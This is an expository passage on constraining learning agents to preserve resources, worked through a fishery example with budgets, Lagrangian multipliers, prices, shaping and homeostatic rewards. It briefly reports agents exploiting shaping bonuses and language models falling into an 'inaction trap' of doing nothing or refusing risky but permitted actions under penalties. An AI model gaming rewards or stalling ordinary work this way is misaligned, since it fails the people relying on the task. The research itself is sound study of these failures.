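Designers can sometimes tell that a kernel is empty without knowing how many fish there are. De Lara and colleagues used a model of the Chilean sea bass fishery to calculate that no catch above 15,166 tonnes a year could last for ever, whatever the starting stock. Landings in 1992 exceeded this limit. The test cannot show that a minimum catch below the limit is sustainable.

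If the kernel is empty, or the system has already left it, the filter will eventually have no permitted action, so the designers have to decide in advance what happens then. Pandya and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, because a driving agent that refuses to steer may hit the obstacle ahead. In a fishery, doing nothing protects the fish but not the people who eat them. Eisenack and colleagues recommend closing an established fishery if the stock is shrinking and the catch is already below its minimum, which gives the fish priority over the catch until the stock recovers.

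Constraints are also harder to combine when actions take different lengths of time to affect them. In the data that De Lara and colleagues use, no sea bass matures before its eighth year. Catching young fish today therefore does not affect next year's breeding stock, so a one-year barrier rule on that stock would permit it. Designers can handle such delays by adding a chain of conditions, but *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) notes that designing the filter and its safe set is no longer simple when several constraints have different delays. A limit on total use over time instead requires including a record of past use in the state.

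### Computing the kernel for complex systems

The running example has one state variable, so a short calculation finds its kernel. The usual numerical method divides the possible states into a grid and works backwards, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Wang and Zhang used a reference grid of about 331,000 points for a simulated car with only three variables, two for position and one for heading. The sea bass model has 36 age groups, so a grid with just ten levels for each would have 10³⁶ points.

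The structure of some systems makes this search unnecessary. In many fishery models, more fish now means more fish later, and more fishing means fewer. De Lara and colleagues show that in such models, designers can find limits on the kernel by simulating only the lowest and highest fishing effort. For pairs of species such as Peruvian hake and anchovy, *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) gives an explicit formula for the kernel that holds under simple conditions on how the populations grow at the edge of the constraints.

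Wang and Zhang instead train neural networks to estimate the kernel from recorded behaviour, without a model of the system. The networks repeat the backward calculation, learning in each round which states led to others still in the set. For the simulated car, which had to avoid a round obstacle, their estimate overlapped with the reference kernel by 99.34 per cent after 46 seconds of training. A competing method that used the car's known dynamics took 2,985 seconds to reach 99.07 per cent.

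They then used the learned estimates as a filter in 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. The filtered agents stayed within the permitted number of violations in every task, and on average committed less than 5 per cent of that number. In the eight robot tasks, the same agents without the filter earned more reward but came close to the limit. The filter clearly helped, but it did not achieve the aim of having no violations.

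The guarantee for the learned kernel also requires that the system have no randomness, that the networks' errors be small, and that safe actions be common enough in the records. A fishery that has always caught about 120 tonnes a year would have few records of smaller catches, so the method could not learn from them which stocks a smaller catch would save.

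## How does an agent learn to stay within a budget?

An action filter limits a fishing agent from outside, so the agent need not know the limit. Designers can instead train the agent to respect a budget, which is a cap on cumulative use. A budget suits a stock that only runs down. For example, in *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) note that repeated actions wear out machinery, and they train agents that may act only a limited number of times. A stock that regrows, such as fish, needs a more complex budget.

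### A cost alongside the reward

A Markov decision process is the model of states, actions and rewards from the first section, with the condition that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost at each step, separate from the reward. The agent must

maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, credit this formulation to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. In the fishery, the cost could be the catch itself, with a budget of 100 tonnes a year. "Expected" means averaged over all the ways that chance could make a run turn out.

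The Lagrangian method turns the two quantities into one score:

reward − multiplier × (cost − budget)

Training then repeats three steps. With the multiplier fixed, the algorithm improves the policy for the combined score. It runs the policy and measures by how much the average cost exceeds the budget. Then it updates the multiplier:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (average cost − budget)

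If the result is negative, the algorithm sets the multiplier to zero. Going over budget raises the penalty in the next round for each unit counted against the budget, and staying under budget lowers it. Designers therefore choose a budget and the algorithm finds the penalty rate, whereas with a fixed penalty they must choose the rate themselves.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

Suppose a fishing agent looks only one year ahead, is rewarded for its catch, and can land at most 120 tonnes a year. Each tonne is worth 1 minus the multiplier, so the agent takes 120 tonnes when the multiplier is below 1 and nothing when it is above 1. With a step size of 0.004, a full catch raises the multiplier by 0.08 and a year without fishing lowers it by 0.4.

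| Year | Multiplier | Stock at start (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 120 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 371 | 120 |
| 13 | 0.96 | 137 | 120 |
| 14 | 1.04 | 64 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.64 | 88 | 120 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier takes thirteen years to pass 1, and by then only 64 tonnes of fish remain. One year without fishing lowers the multiplier to 0.64, so the agent starts fishing again and catches almost all the remaining fish. After that, the catch is practically zero. The long-run average catch is therefore well under 100 tonnes a year, and the constraint holds.

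A step size of 0.02 would have saved the fish. The multiplier would pass 1 after three years, and the fleet would repeat a cycle of three full catches and one closed year. The average catch would be only 90 tonnes, because the multiplier stops at zero and loses part of the credit for the closed year. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that the possible loss of long-run reward grows in proportion to the step size, so designers who want a faster reaction have to risk losing more reward.

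No fixed multiplier makes this agent catch 100 tonnes. At exactly 1, every catch gets the same score, so the agent has no reason to prefer 100. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same problem in a simple monitoring task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. If both regions' multipliers are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, the most its movements allow. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that region permanently. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same. The robot would meet the targets if it chose at random, with equal chances, between the two moves allowed at each step, but no pair of multipliers makes that policy score higher than all the others. The Lagrangian method meets the targets on average over time by switching policies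 as the multipliers rise and fall.

The difficulty in the fishery would disappear if each extra tonne were worth less than the one before. The right multiplier would then make 100 tonnes the single best catch, and the policy could converge on that catch.

The fishing agent also responds to a new multiplier immediately, while agents in real training usually respond late. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a policy and its multipliers together on the monitoring task, one multiplier passed 1 at about iteration 382,000, but the policy didn't switch until about iteration 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in between, which made the temporary violation larger.

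The method therefore relies on overruns during training. The right penalty isn't known at the start, and only a measured overrun shows that the current penalty is too low. Overruns in a simulator do no harm, but fish caught during training at sea can't be put back.

### What an average allows

Even a fully trained policy can meet an average constraint and still destroy a stock. If a hundred fisheries used a policy that leaves 600 tonnes of fish nine times in ten and none otherwise, the average would be 540 tonnes, above a required minimum of 400, but about ten of the fisheries would be empty.

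*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with two actions. Going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and the agent can then choose again. Going right ends the run. If the average damage may not exceed 5, the best policy without memory goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is 5, but about a third of runs exceed that, and about one in 38 reaches 20 or more. An agent that counts its moves can go left exactly five times and then right, which earns the same average reward and never does more than 5 units of damage.

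A constraint that holds almost surely, meaning with probability one, rules out both the empty fisheries and the runs with excessive damage. But a policy that depends only on the current state handles such constraints badly. In the two-action task, the state is the same before the first move left and before the sixth. The only memoryless policy that is certain to stay within the budget never goes left, so it earns nothing.

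The average can also hide differences that aren't due to chance. Sootla and colleagues trained agents to balance a fully predictable double pendulum. Agents trained with average constraints learned to exceed the budget from some starting positions and compensate by staying under it from others.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

The remedy is to let the agent see how much of its budget is left. Sootla and colleagues add a variable z to the state, which starts at the full budget d and changes at every step:

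next z = (z − cost) / discount factor for costs

The division is needed because a discounted budget gives later costs less weight, so the remaining budget can cover more of them. Sootla and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 in their experiments, which reduces the rule to subtraction.

The agent's reward also changes to −n, where n is a large number, once z is negative, and stays the same while z is zero or more. If n were infinite, any policy with a chance of overspending would have an infinitely bad score. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best policy for the problem with infinite n, if its score is finite, is also the best of all policies that stay within the budget with probability one. With a finite n, the agent's policy only approximates that policy.

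The change affects only the environment, so designers can use it with most standard learning algorithms. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal near an unsafe area, and each step inside the area used up part of a budget of 20. The table shows Sootla and colleagues' results during training, with the same underlying algorithm in all three rows.

| Method | Average cost | Cost at the 90th percentile | Average reward |
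|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 16.2 | 52 | 2.89 |
| Lagrangian | 19.2 | 52 | 2.96 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 0.2 | 0 | 2.77 |

The Lagrangian agent met its constraint on average cost, but so did the agent with no constraint, and at least a tenth of each agent's runs incurred a cost of 52 or more. The agent whose state included the budget incurred no cost in at least 99 per cent of runs. It earned slightly less reward and left nearly all its budget unused, which suggests that it was more cautious than necessary.

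A robot-arm task with a budget of 10 better shows how an agent uses its budget. The Lagrangian agent used 6.4 on average, but 14.9 at the 99th percentile. The agent whose state included the budget used 4.5 on average and 9.1 at the 99th percentile.

Sootla and colleagues also removed z, the remaining budget, from the state but kept the altered reward. On the double pendulum, the agent then acted more cautiously, leaving much of the budget unused and doing its task worse. On a simpler pendulum, removing z made little difference, because all runs started in nearly the same position and used up the budget at nearly the same rate. Designers who tested only the simpler task could easily conclude that the agent doesn't need to see its budget.

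An agent that sees its budget can also adapt to a different one. When Sootla and colleagues gave the agent a random budget between 5 and 100 in each training run, it learned one policy that worked for budgets of both 40 and 80. They did not test the method with several budgets at once, and it does not prevent overspending during training, since the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it.

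Masking can close the second gap when the amount of budget each action uses is known beforehand. The glucose controller of Mguni and colleagues, described in the previous section, also includes its remaining budgets in its state, and it excludes any action that would exceed them. It therefore stays within budget from the first step of training. This requires that doing nothing always be possible and use none of the budget, which isn't the case in a fishery with a minimum catch.

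Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead add the multiplier to the state. They train a policy for every value the multiplier might take, then keep updating the multiplier after training ends. The agent can then change its behavior as soon as the multiplier changes, without the delay that enlarged the violations in their other experiment. But the multiplier only sets a penalty based on past overspending, so the agent can still exceed the budget for a while if the reward outweighs the current penalty. They guarantee with probability one that the agent will stay within the budget, but only on average over an endless run.

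### Limits that must hold at every step

An anytime constraint requires cumulative cost to stay within the budget at every step, not just at the end. If costs are never negative, the two conditions are equivalent, because an agent that exceeds the budget can't get back within it. Sootla and colleagues rely on this equivalence.

The equivalence fails when a stock regrows, because regrowth replaces what was taken. If the fleet in the first section had stopped fishing when 64 tonnes were left, the stock would have met a floor of 400 tonnes eight years later, despite having spent many years below it. To rule this out, the designers have to check the stock against the floor every year.

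It is also harder to optimise within a strict budget than within an average one. Suppose a fleet can fish each of fifty grounds completely or not at all, and each ground has a value and a cost. Finding the most valuable set within a strict budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. An average budget is much easier, because the fleet can choose at random between a set that costs slightly too much and one that costs less, and linear programming finds the best mixture efficiently.

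The difficulty depends on how finely the designers measure use of the budget. A budget of 1,000 tonnes counted in whole tonnes has 1,001 levels, and a planner can work through them all. The same budget counted in kilograms has about a million levels. Adding a second budget of the same size multiplies the number again. Designers can round each use up to a coarser unit, which keeps the agent within its budget but rules out some plans that would also have stayed within it. Castellano and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting damage in whole units, so a budget of 5 has only six levels.

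### A budget for a stock that regrows

A discounted budget grows over time even if the fish stock does not. With a cost discount factor of 0.95, whatever remains of the budget grows by 5.3 per cent a year. If the cost is the amount by which catch exceeds regrowth, a discounted budget of 400 tonnes lets the agent deplete the stock by 20 tonnes every year indefinitely, because the remaining budget falls from 400 to 380 tonnes and division by 0.95 brings it back to 400. At that rate, a stock of 500 tonnes would be gone in 25 years.

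To protect the fish, the budget has to regrow as they do. The natural choice is the margin between the stock and its floor:

next margin = margin + regrowth − catch

The margin is the stock minus the floor, so with a stock of 500 tonnes and a floor of 200, the agent starts with a margin of 300. Regrowth here depends on the whole stock, including the floor. As in Sauté RL, the agent receives its usual reward while the margin is zero or more and a large penalty otherwise. If the designers also require a minimum catch, the stock can be outside the viability kernel even while the margin is positive, so the agent has to plan far enough ahead to keep the stock inside the kernel.

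An agent that can see the stock doesn't need the margin as a separate variable, because it can subtract the floor itself. The variable is more useful when the fish aren't counted every year and the agent has to keep a running estimate, but errors in the assumed regrowth then accumulate. Suppose the estimate uses a growth rate of 0.4, the true rate is 0.3, and the agent takes 100 tonnes a year from a stock of 500 tonnes. The estimate stays at 500 tonnes, while the real stock runs out in year thirteen.

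Some stocks recover in a simpler way. In Mguni and colleagues' controller, another variable records the lasting effects of earlier actions. It keeps a fixed fraction of its value at each step, and new actions add to it. The same rule could describe groundwater that loses a fixed share of its pollution every year. It doesn't describe fish, because under this rule even the most severe damage fades, while a fish population that has died out never returns.

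Designers may also tolerate a few years below the floor, and then the budget is a number of years. Castellano and colleagues give a way to calculate the smallest budget that is certain to be enough. For each state and action, it is

worst case over possible next states of (damage on the way + smallest budget needed from there)

where damage is 1 if the step can cause any and 0 otherwise. Suppose a bad year is one in which the yearly count finds fewer than 400 tonnes. If the fishery closes at once, a stock of 300 tonnes will have one more bad count, a stock of 200 will have two, and a stock of 100 will have four. An agent with 200 tonnes of fish and two bad years left in its budget therefore has to stop fishing immediately.

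This calculation depends on which outcomes are possible, but not on how likely they are, so it can work with fairly little data. With 100 states, 10 actions and no possible outcome rarer than 1 in 100, about 1,520 trials of each action in each state are enough to find every outcome with 95 per cent confidence. Some of those trials would cause the damage that the budget is meant to limit, so the method is much better suited to a simulator than to a real fishery.

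### Episodes that begin with a full stock

Simulators usually train agents in episodes of fixed length and reset the environment between them. The reset can hide depletion from both the agent and its designers. In the second section, the agent with 120-tonne boats and a ten-year horizon took a full catch every year and left 241 tonnes of fish. If it trains in ten-year episodes, the stock returns to 500 tonnes at the start of each one. Over a thousand episodes, the agent takes ten thousand years of full catches without experiencing a shortage, but at sea the same policy runs out of fish in year fourteen.

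Resets also make the earlier Lagrangian agent look successful. If a simulator restores the stock to 500 tonnes before each year, the multiplier eventually settles into a cycle of five full catches and one closed year. The average catch is exactly 100 tonnes a year, so the agent meets the constraint. But the same rule with the same step size wiped out the stock when it was not restored.

A budget that starts afresh with each episode has a similar problem. Suppose the agent may catch 1,000 tonnes of fish per decade, an average of 100 a year, which regrowth can replace if the stock stays at 500 tonnes. An agent that looks only one year ahead uses up the budget as fast as it can, taking 120 tonnes a year for eight years, 40 in the ninth and none in the tenth. If the simulator resets the stock each decade, this goes on indefinitely. If the stock carries over instead, it is down to 453 tonnes after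 the first decade and 331 after the second, and the fish run out in year 27 even though the agent never exceeds its budget.

Designers can start each episode with the stock the previous one left, or with a random stock that is sometimes low. They can also reward the agent for the fish that remain at the end, as described in the second section. Whichever they choose, they should test the finished policy in a single long run, because a test with the same resets as training would hide the same depletion.

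### Tasks that never reset

A continuing task has no episodes, and designers judge the agent by its long-run averages. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, September 2026) adapts the budget variable to this setting. The variable, z, tracks cumulative violation. It starts at zero, rises when the agent uses more than the constraint allows and falls when it uses less. The algorithm plans in blocks of steps, but z and the state of the environment carry over from one block to the next.

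The reward at each step is

usual reward + Φ(z) − Φ(next z)

where Φ is a penalty function. It is zero when z is zero or negative, rises slowly at first as z becomes positive, and then rises in a straight line. The agent pays when its violation grows and gets the payment back when the violation shrinks. Over a whole run, these payments cancel out except for Φ of the final violation. The straight line keeps the penalty for any single step bounded, which the proofs need.

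Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation and the total reward lost compared with the best policy both grow roughly as the square root of the number of steps, which is close to the best possible rate. Earlier efficient methods for the same class of problems had a bound that grew as the number of steps to the power of two-thirds. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the two bounds are 1,000 and 10,000. Yu and colleagues explain that the better rate is hard to prove when a changing multiplier keeps changing the reward the agent is trying to maximise. In their method, the reward function stays fixed while z changes. The result covers only problems with few enough states and actions to list in a table.

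The average violation per step shrinks towards zero, but the total can keep growing, so the guarantee does not keep a stock above a floor. The variable also lets the agent save up credit. Suppose the limit is 100 tonnes a year and the fleet takes 80 tonnes a year for twenty years. It then has 400 tonnes of credit and can take 120 tonnes a year for the next twenty without penalty. But the stock grows by only 214 tonnes in the first twenty years, from 500 to 714, because regrowth slows as the sea fills up. After the next twenty it is down to 148 tonnes, although the fleet has averaged exactly 100 tonnes a year and z has never been above zero.

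The guarantee also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Roughly, Yu and colleagues require that from any state the agent might keep returning to, some policy can reach any other such state. A reservoir that refills with rain meets this condition, but a fishery that can die out does not, because no policy leads from an empty sea back to 500 tonnes of fish. An agent that learns in a continuing task may therefore get only one chance to find out how many fish it has to leave.

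## Can a penalty or a price replace the constraint?

A penalty forbids nothing. The agent may take any catch it likes, but it earns less when the stock falls. The simplest version for the fishery adds the yearly change in the stock to the reward, multiplied by a price p:

reward = catch + p × (next stock − stock)

The agent pays a price p for each tonne the stock shrinks and receives p for each tonne it grows. At the right price, the agent leaves as many fish as it would under a well-chosen floor. It may still take them all if the price is too low or the fish grow more slowly than the designers believed.

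### How the price changes the optimum

Assume again that fishing costs nothing, that the agent has no yearly catch limit and that it knows the regrowth curve. If it leaves one more tonne in the water, it gives up a tonne of catch but saves the penalty, so the tonne costs it 1 − p this year. Next year it can take the tonne back along with the extra regrowth. It earns 1 − p for the tonne itself and the full 1 for each tonne of extra regrowth, because catching new growth doesn't shrink the stock. The agent therefore stops fishing where

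discount factor × (1 − p + marginal regrowth) = 1 − p

which rearranges to

marginal regrowth = (1/discount factor − 1) × (1 − p)

With p = 0, this is Clark's rule from the second section. A higher price lowers the growth a tonne must produce for the agent to leave it in the sea. The table uses a discount factor of 0.7, at which an agent without a penalty empties the sea in the first year.

| Price p | Marginal regrowth needed | Stock held (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
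|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 34.3% | 71 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 232 | 71 |
| 0.8 | 8.6% | 393 | 95 |
| 1 | 0% | 500 | 100 |
| 1.2 | −8.6% | 607 | 95 |

When the price p is above 1, the agent loses reward on every tonne it draws from the stock. It still fishes at p = 1.2, because a crowded stock regrows less and the agent earns reward from regrowth. At a price of about 1.93 or more, it never fishes.

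A price above 1 can protect something that the catch doesn't depend on, such as the seabirds that need 800 tonnes of fish. But the price required depends on how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.7, a price of 1.56 keeps the stock at 800 tonnes. With a factor of 0.95, the same price keeps only 537 tonnes, and the designers would have to raise it to 5.56 to keep 800.

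Paying the agent p when the stock grows also matters. Suppose the designers only charge for declines, at p = 0.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 that starts with 500 tonnes still stops reducing the stock at 232. If it starts with 100 tonnes, it keeps the stock at 100, because adding a tonne would mean giving up a tonne of catch, and the extra regrowth, 0.32 tonnes a year from the next year on, is worth only 0.75 tonnes today. With the payment for growth, the net loss from adding a tonne is equivalent to only 0.5 tonnes of catch, so the agent rebuilds the stock to 232.

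### Depletion as a cost

At p = 1, the reward is the catch minus the drop in the stock, so it equals the regrowth. A business similarly subtracts the wear on its machines from its income. Arrow and colleagues' estimates of national wealth apply the same idea to a country's oil and forests.

This reward would have shown that the fleet catching 120 tonnes a year was depleting the stock. The fleet's catch was the same for thirteen years, but its reward would have fallen from 100 in the first year to 81 in the tenth and 47 in the thirteenth. Over its whole life the fleet would have earned 1,148 instead of 1,648, because the 500 tonnes of original stock would no longer count as income.

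An agent with this reward keeps 500 tonnes at any discount factor above zero, since a stock of that size regrows the most. If the agent looks only one year ahead, every catch scores the same, because this year's regrowth depends on the fish already in the water.

A mineral deposit doesn't regrow, so at p = 1 even a patient agent is indifferent between mining it and leaving it alone. If mining is free, the agent takes everything at once below that price and never starts above it. No fixed price makes it spread the mining over a century. The designers would need a budget or a reward with diminishing returns to do that.

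### A penalty that cancels itself

Reinforcement learning practitioners often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, which they call reward shaping. Shaping can go wrong if the agent learns to collect the extra rewards instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that never changes which policies are best. It uses a potential, meaning any function that assigns a number to each state:

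extra reward = discount factor × potential of next state − potential of current state

If the potential is p times the stock, the fishing agent's reward becomes

catch + p × (discount factor × next stock − stock)

Adding p × (γ × next stock − current stock) to each year's reward, where γ is the discount factor, gives no protection, although it looks almost the same as the depletion penalty. Each year's stock appears twice in the agent's total, once with a plus sign as "next stock" and once with a minus sign a year later, and after discounting the two cancel. Only −p × the initial stock remains, which is the same for every policy and so doesn't affect which one the agent chooses.

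With p = 0.5, a discount factor of 0.7 and 500 tonnes at the start, the value of every policy falls by exactly 250. Taking 600 tonnes at once falls in value from 600 to 350, and catching 100 tonnes a year forever falls from 333 to 83. Taking everything at once is still worth more, so the agent still empties the sea.

The original penalty works because it leaves out the discount factor. It equals the self-cancelling version plus p × (1 − discount factor) × next stock, so its whole effect on the agent's choice comes from this extra term, which is a yearly reward for fish left in the water. At p = 0.5, the reward is 0.15 per tonne per year with a discount factor of 0.7, and 0.025 with a factor of 0.95. An engineer who adds the discount factor to match the standard shaping formula removes this reward and the protection it provides.

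If the agent doesn't discount, the yearly payment is also zero, and the penalties over a run of fixed length add up to p × (final stock − initial stock). They therefore act as a price on the fish that remain at the end. With a ten-year horizon and a price below 1, such an agent still catches every fish in the tenth year.

Ng and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary. Unless designers know more about how the environment behaves, any extra reward that does not take this form can change the best policy in some environment. A depletion penalty cannot take this form, because its purpose is to change the policy, but designers should check what else it changes. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not based on a potential.

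A fishery that rewards growth in the stock without penalizing decline would fail this way. With a bonus of 0.5 per tonne of growth, a fleet could catch nothing one year while the stock rose from 500 to 600 tonnes, then catch 196 tonnes the next year and bring it back to 500. Its average catch would be 98 tonnes a year, slightly below the 100 it could catch by keeping the stock at 500, but its average reward would be 123.

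### When the growth rate is wrong

Suppose the designers believe that the growth rate is 0.4 and set the price at 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.7, this should leave 71 tonnes of fish. If the true rate is 0.3 and the agent has learned this from experience, it takes everything. The agent leaves a tonne in the water only if marginal regrowth is at least 34.3 per cent, and here it is at most 30 per cent. Any price above 0.067 saves some fish when the growth rate is 0.4, but when the growth rate is 0.3, the price has to be above 0.3.

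A higher price gives more room for error. At p = 0.5, the same mistake lowers the stock from 232 tonnes to 143. A floor of 232 tonnes would keep the stock at 232 despite the mistake, and the catch would fall from 71 to 53 tonnes a year instead. The designers have to know the size of the stock to enforce the floor, but they don't have to predict how the agent will respond to a price.

### Prices and limits compared

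Economists have long debated when to control something with a price and when with a limit. Weitzman pointed out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that with full knowledge the choice makes no difference, because for each limit there is a price that produces the same result, and finding either takes the same information. This equivalence can fail if costs or benefits have an irregular shape, since there may be no price that leads to the desired quantity.

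The choice between a limit and a price matters when the planner has to set one before learning the true costs. In the fishery, the regulated quantity could be the tonnes of fish left in the water. Leaving fish costs the agent some of its catch and benefits everyone who depends on the stock. A limit fixes the stock but leaves the cost uncertain. Under a price, the agent decides how many fish to leave based on the true cost, which the planner doesn't know, so the stock is uncertain.

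Weitzman approximated costs and benefits by simple curves near the best quantity. Let c be the rate at which the cost of leaving one more tonne rises with each tonne left, and b the rate at which its benefit falls. Then

advantage of a price = variance of the error in marginal cost × (c − b) / (2c²)

A limit is better if b is larger than c. In the table, the planner's estimate of marginal cost is typically wrong by 0.1, so the variance is 0.01. The typical error in the stock under a price is 0.1/c.

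| b | c | Typical error in the stock under a price (tonnes) | Advantage of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 50 | −10 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 500 | −100 |

In the middle row, benefits change quickly with the size of the stock, as they do near a threshold. The village in the fourth section, which needs 99 tonnes of fish a year and has no other food, is an extreme case. In the bottom row, the agent's marginal cost is almost flat, so a small mistake in the price changes the stock a lot. Weitzman concluded that prices "can be a disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can".

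Both conditions are probably common among the stocks that AI systems use. In the simulated energy reserve, the last unit is as easy to draw as the first, so if the price is slightly too low, increasing difficulty won't slow the agent down. Trust may also have thresholds, because a user who leaves a service may not come back.

The case for a price is stronger when the stock is well above any threshold and its value per unit changes little. It is stronger still when many agents share the stock and their costs differ independently, because those that can cut back cheaply will do so first. An equal limit for each agent would ignore these differences.

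Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantity limits also assumes that the planner can't revise them immediately. If the planner could revise them continuously and the response were instant, the choice between them wouldn't matter. The learned multiplier in the previous section is a price that adjusts automatically, but it can rise too slowly to save the fish.

In fisheries, a tax can be a more cautious choice than a limit. According to Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), Weitzman found in 2002 that a tax works better than individual transferable quotas when the uncertainty is about how the stock reproduces. This is because a tax can ensure that enough fish escape the nets to breed, which a catch quota can't guarantee.

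In the second section's example, a tonne sells for 1 and costs 100/S to catch when S tonnes are in the water. With a tax of 0.75 on each tonne landed, a fleet that considers only the current season stops fishing when the stock falls to 400 tonnes, because going further would lose money. If the growth rate turns out to be 0.3 instead of 0.4, the fleet still stops at 400, and its catch falls from 96 tonnes a year to 72. A fixed quota of 96 tonnes a year would exceed the peak regrowth of 75 tonnes a year and eventually exhaust the stock.

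The tax works here without anyone counting the fish, because the fleet stops when the rising cost of fishing makes it unprofitable. If fishing were free, the same fleet would take every fish at any tax below 1. A floor on the stock would be safe in both cases, but the manager would have to know how many fish there were.

### Targets and diminishing returns

The penalty so far is the same for each lost tonne, however much of the stock remains, but designers can make it rise as the stock falls. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) draws on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and water within a healthy range. An agent with a homeostatic objective loses reward for having too much as well as too little. For objectives without a natural upper limit, such as money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, so that a large gain in one objective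 doesn't make up for neglecting another.

A blog post from January 2025, Pihlakas's *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, gives a simple formula:

reward = −sum of weight × (target − actual)²

Squaring the deviations keeps the penalty low for small ones and makes it high for large ones. Pihlakas calls the resulting safety objectives soft constraints, because the agent can trade them off a little, but the penalty grows faster the further it goes.

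In the fishery, the designers could reward the agent with

catch − 0.001 × (500 − next stock)²

The penalty applies every year that the stock is below its target. With a discount factor of 0.7, the agent keeps a stock of 383 tonnes. A constant price of 0.78 on changes in the stock has almost the same effect. The table compares the two when the growth rate or the value of fish differs from what the designers expected.

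| Growth rate | Value of a tonne caught | Stock under the constant price (tonnes) | Stock under the squared penalty (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 382 | 383 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 343 | 376 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 173 | 308 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 105 |

The squared penalty protects the stock much better, but a high enough price can still outweigh it. If a tonne of fish becomes worth 50, the agent takes them all. The penalty here should also apply only when the stock is below the target, unless too many fish would cause harm.

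Diminishing returns on both the catch and the stock protect the stock in a different way. If the reward is the logarithm of the catch plus the logarithm of the next stock, the stock settles at 396 tonnes whatever a tonne is worth, because doubling the value of fish adds a constant to the reward and leaves the best policy unchanged. That level still depends on the growth rate, and would be 292 tonnes at a rate of 0.3.

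Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested a reward in which gains count logarithmically and the penalty for losses grows exponentially, so a gain of 3 adds 1.4 to the score and a loss of 3 subtracts 19. In a foraging task with an added resource that didn't run out, their agent collected more of the new resource with very little harm to the old one. They found that the method avoided some problems of rewards with a sharp threshold.

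But agents don't necessarily learn the behavior such a reward is meant to encourage. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms for about a million steps each in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent had to keep its food level within a healthy range. Simple handwritten rules scored 8.2 on average, but the trained agents scored between −90.7 and −92.4 when the layout varied, about the same as an agent that moved at random.

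In another of the worlds, food regrew more slowly as it became scarce and stopped regrowing when none was left. The random agent scored 9.0 there, and no trained agent averaged more than 5.9, even when the layout never changed. The random agent took longer to find the food, which gave it time to spread. This world rewarded only eating, so the result shows how agents fail without a stock penalty. The food-level result is more worrying for designers who hope to rely on targets, because those agents failed even though the score penalised both hunger and overeating.

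Another objection, from a commenter on the 2025 blog post, is that an agent with a target of 100 paperclips might build a second agent that works without limit to make sure there are always 100. Pihlakas replied that building such an agent takes resources, that a well-designed agent would have other objectives which the second agent might harm, and that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. This reply answers the objection only if the other objectives cover the harm the second agent would do.

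### Training language-model agents with penalties

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language models with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for each forbidden action. A program checks each action against fixed rules. It subtracts from the reward when the model breaks a rule, such as a ban on deleting files destructively, and adds to it when the model does what a rule requires, such as reading a file before changing it. The penalties don't directly concern stocks.

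The training method compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns from an attempt only if its reward differs from the group's average. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, they get the same task reward, so the model learns nothing from that reward. Penalties can still separate the careful attempts from the careless ones.

Li and Shi trained a small model five times with each kind of reward on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which a model types commands into a real computer system.

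| | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in completed tasks is within the variation between runs. The model with the penalty was also more active, so it didn't avoid violations by doing less. But it completed so few tasks that the experiment can't show how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance.

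A penalty without a task reward can lead a model to do nothing. In a theorem-proving experiment, Li and Shi penalised each step that the proof checker rejected and gave no reward for finishing a proof. The model's success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs, because attempting nothing is the easiest way to avoid errors. They call this the inaction trap. When they added credit for progress, the model still collapsed in two runs but reached full success in the third.

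The fishing agent would have the same problem if its designers removed the catch from its reward and left only the penalty. It would never fish, at any positive price. Keeping the catch in the reward doesn't prevent this if the price is above the limit of 1.93.

Badly chosen rules can make a model avoid acting even when it also receives a task reward. In simulated airline customer service, generic rules, such as confirming before a risky action, led the model to stop taking risky actions altogether. Rules based on the airline's own procedures removed this problem, but they never did better on average than the task reward alone.

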